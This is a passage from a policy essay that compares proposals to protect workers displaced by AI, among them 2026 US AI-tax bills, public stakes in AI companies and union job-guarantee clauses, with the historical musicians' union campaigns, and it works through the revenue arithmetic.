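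A developer can add to its stockpile of training data by having one model write thousands of solutions and discarding those that fail an automatic check. It can then train the next model on the rest. This works well for computer code, because tests can show whether it works. It works less well where only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one, so experts in those fields have more bargaining power.

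A boycott is also weak because foreign workers could supply the demonstrations instead. In 1942 the British Musicians' Union helped the AFM by blocking exports of records, but demonstrations can be sent abroad over the internet, so a boycott would need allies wherever people have the same skill. A refusal might delay AI in a small specialism with few experts, but it would probably fail in most office work.

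### Proposals to tax AI

A government can tax AI without anyone refusing work. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that the leading AI companies pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, so replacing workers with AI would also shrink the budget that supports the unemployed.

The main bills of 2026 differ in what they tax and whom they would pay. The details below come from *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Roll Call, 2026).

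| Bill and main sponsor | Source of money | Use of money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act, Rep. Greg Casar, August | 2% of the value of tokens sold or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher; both rates rise if unemployment passes 5% | Jobs in building, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| AI Horizon Fund, Sen. Mark Kelly, September | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits, plus a $30 billion advance from the Treasury | Unemployment benefits of at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks, paid training, help for small businesses |
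| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, Sen. Bernie Sanders, June | Half the shares of large AI companies | Payments to the public, education, health care and housing |

None of these had become law by late 2026. Casar introduced his bill with two other Democrats, but in late September neither Kelly nor Sanders had a co-sponsor. In October Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes a separate insurance scheme for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

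### What 3 per cent of AI revenue would pay

If AI companies took in a hypothetical $200 billion a year in the United States, the 3 per cent tax in Casar's bill would raise $6 billion a year.

| Displaced workers | Payment to each per year |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | $12,000 |
| 1 million | $6,000 |
| 5 million | $1,200 |

Someone who had earned $60,000 a year would receive $22,500 under Kelly's formula of 75 per cent of wages for 26 weeks. Paying that to a million people would require a tax of 11.25 per cent. Casar would spend the money on jobs instead. At $60,000 a job, $6 billion would pay for 100,000 jobs, or only one for every ten people in the middle row, though that is a better ratio than the record fund achieved.

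The payments are small because AI is cheap. If an agent does a $60,000 job for $10,000 a year, a 3 per cent tax on that spending raises $300. In the middle row, taxing agents that replaced workers raises only $10 billion of the $200 billion, so 95 per cent of the fund comes from uses of AI that displaced nobody. A tax on that agent alone would have to be 600 per cent to replace the lost wage. The agent would then cost $70,000, so the employer would keep the worker.

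### Slower adoption, avoidance and counting

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center argue that an AI tax can't do both things its supporters want, which are to slow AI and raise a lot of money, because a tax high enough to slow AI shrinks its own base. They would rather tax income from capital more heavily. The economist Pascual Restrepo warns, according to PYMNTS, that making computing more expensive would also hold back drug discovery and fraud detection.

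In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest taxing the tokens that consumers use and exempting businesses, so that the tax does not discourage investment. This is a sensible way to raise general revenue. But an employer who replaces clerks with AI agents is a business user, so the exemption would cover the use that displaces workers.

Jackson and Kanik would leave AI untaxed and tax the people who build it. This loses no output in their model because they make the strong assumption that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes their wages. If the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate on builders rises at first and later falls, because builders become so well paid that a smaller share of their wages is enough. If the aim is for everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. If one company controls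 AI, its early profits are too small to cover the workers' losses. A fund that relied on a profits tax would therefore be shortest of money at the start, which is a good argument for an advance like the one in Kelly's bill.

Producers seriously weakened the AFM's 5 per cent charge on television films by moving recording work abroad to avoid it. The Cato Institute (2026) expects heavy AI taxes to move development offshore too. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes charging the tax where the customer buys the service. An American firm would then pay the same tax on a foreign model as on a domestic one, provided the foreign seller could be made to collect it.

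Open-weight models are harder to tax, because a firm that runs one on its own computers doesn't buy tokens. Casar's bill would tax the firm if it used the model to cut workforce costs. But a firm that let its staff shrink through retirements could say it was using the model for something else.

Units of AI labour are harder to count than records were. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asks, "What counts as one robot?" He has the same doubt about tokens. A model can use ten times as many tokens on one day's work as on another, so a flat tax per token could make the tax on a day's work vary tenfold. Taxing revenue avoids that problem, but a company that sells AI as part of a larger software subscription decides for itself how much of the price is for AI.

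The AFM never managed to count the people it was trying to compensate. Several bills would require employers or agencies to report layoffs caused by AI, but those reports would miss young people whom firms never hired. These young people usually wouldn't qualify for unemployment benefits either. Casar's public jobs could reach them, and Kelly's training grants might too.

### Public ownership of AI companies

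Performers' unions never won a share of the record companies or studios. Sanders's bill would give the public half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. A stake gains value as AI does, even while the companies have no profits to tax. It also doesn't require anyone to define a token. Korinek and Lockwood favour public funds of this kind as insurance, because the funds would pay little if AI stalls and a lot if it transforms the economy.

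The size of the stake is in dispute. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a stake one-tenth the size of the one Sanders wants. *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026) reports a warning from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, that companies or shareholders could challenge a compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. The article also reports that President Trump has discussed government stakes with the industry. A government with a large stake would profit from the same automation it might need to restrain.

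Whoever sets up a public fund also has to choose between paying everyone and paying only displaced workers. If the fund held $1 trillion of shares and paid out 4 per cent a year, the $40 billion would come to about $118 each for 340 million Americans, or $40,000 each for a million displaced workers. The larger payment would do far more for people who lost their jobs, but a fund that pays every voter probably has a better chance of surviving a change of government.

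### Job guarantees in union contracts

Some unions outside entertainment have negotiated job protections that resemble the old hiring quotas:

- **Eastern Illinois University.** A 2026 agreement bars the university from eliminating union positions through layoffs, or reducing appointments, "as a direct result" of generative AI, according to the AFT (2026), the American Federation of Teachers.
- **Solid State Books, Washington, D.C.** A three-year contract allows AI to enhance employees' work but not to "replace or displace human labor". It covers seven people (Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*).
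- **Kaiser Permanente.** The health care company agreed with the Alliance of Health Care Unions to give workers a say in its decisions about AI (MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*).

Ontario's public-sector unions are also seeking AI clauses, but an arbitration ruling there shows that employers are resisting (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*, 2026).

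The university's clause protects people who already have jobs. If a department of 20 lost two people a year to retirement and replaced neither, it would shrink by half in five years without laying anyone off. The American radio quotas set how much stations spent on musicians, which gave newcomers a chance as well. The bookshop's wording is broader than the university's and might cover a vacancy that the owner fills with software.

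Job guarantees also work best where the employer has few rivals. A university or hospital can keep staff it might have replaced and still have students or patients, but an accounting firm that kept them could lose clients to a cheaper firm with no union. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommends bargaining for a whole industry at once, which would put every firm under the same terms. Hollywood already has something close to this, since the AMPTP bargains on behalf of the major studios.

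### Consent and public support

Consent is valuable to actors because audiences can recognise their faces and voices. The actors' union wants Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which Swezey describes as giving people ownership of their own voice and likeness. The act would help a lecturer whose university made an AI version of her, but not a translator whose work was used to train a general model along with the work of thousands of others. The translator's refusal would make no noticeable difference to the model, so the developer has no reason to pay for her consent. Consent will probably protect few people other than well-known experts and those whose employers want to copy them by name.

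Appeals to the public may work better now than they did for cinema musicians, because people only have to vote for a tax, whereas Weber needed customers to buy more expensive tickets every week. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 per cent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, and another in which 69 per cent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. However, campaigning groups published both polls, and answering a poll takes no more effort than signing Weber's coupon did.

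### Bargaining and legislation

In a speech reported by Swezey, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who negotiates for the actors, calls collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. He is right about speed, since unions already have AI clauses in force while the bills to tax AI are still pending in Congress, as is the bill for a radio royalty.

However, only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so union contracts cover a small share of the workforce. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* proposes extending coverage through the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to organise. Even then, people who have lost their jobs no longer have an employer to bargain with and must rely on other workers, as the dismissed pit players did. Contracts are therefore better for deciding how an employer may use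 AI, and legislation is better for paying people AI has already displaced.

### Protecting workers at consumers' expense

Many economists object that restrictions help people who already have jobs at everyone else's expense. Suppose an engineer does a task for $225 and an agent can do it acceptably for $120. If a rule reserves the task for people, buyers who hire the engineer pay $105 more, and a buyer who can afford only $150 goes without. British listeners similarly went without when needle time kept pop records off the radio.

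The usual reply is that consumers are also workers, and that saving $105 does little to make up for losing a salary. The Jackson and Kanik model supports part of each argument. Cheaper AI makes the economy rich enough to leave every group of workers better off, but only if the gains are redistributed, which Congress has not yet agreed to do. Without redistribution, a restriction may be the only protection a displaced worker can get. Restrictions are easiest to defend when they are temporary and give people time to retrain or retire, and hardest to defend when they keep a service such as medical advice expensive for people who need it.

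Supporters of AI taxes also argue that the market already favours automation. According to Osmonbekov, Bill Gates says the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". An American employer pays 7.65 per cent in payroll tax on most wages, which comes to $4,590 on a $60,000 job. Under Casar's bill, the tax on the $10,000 agent that replaced that worker would be $300, so most of the tax advantage of automation would remain.
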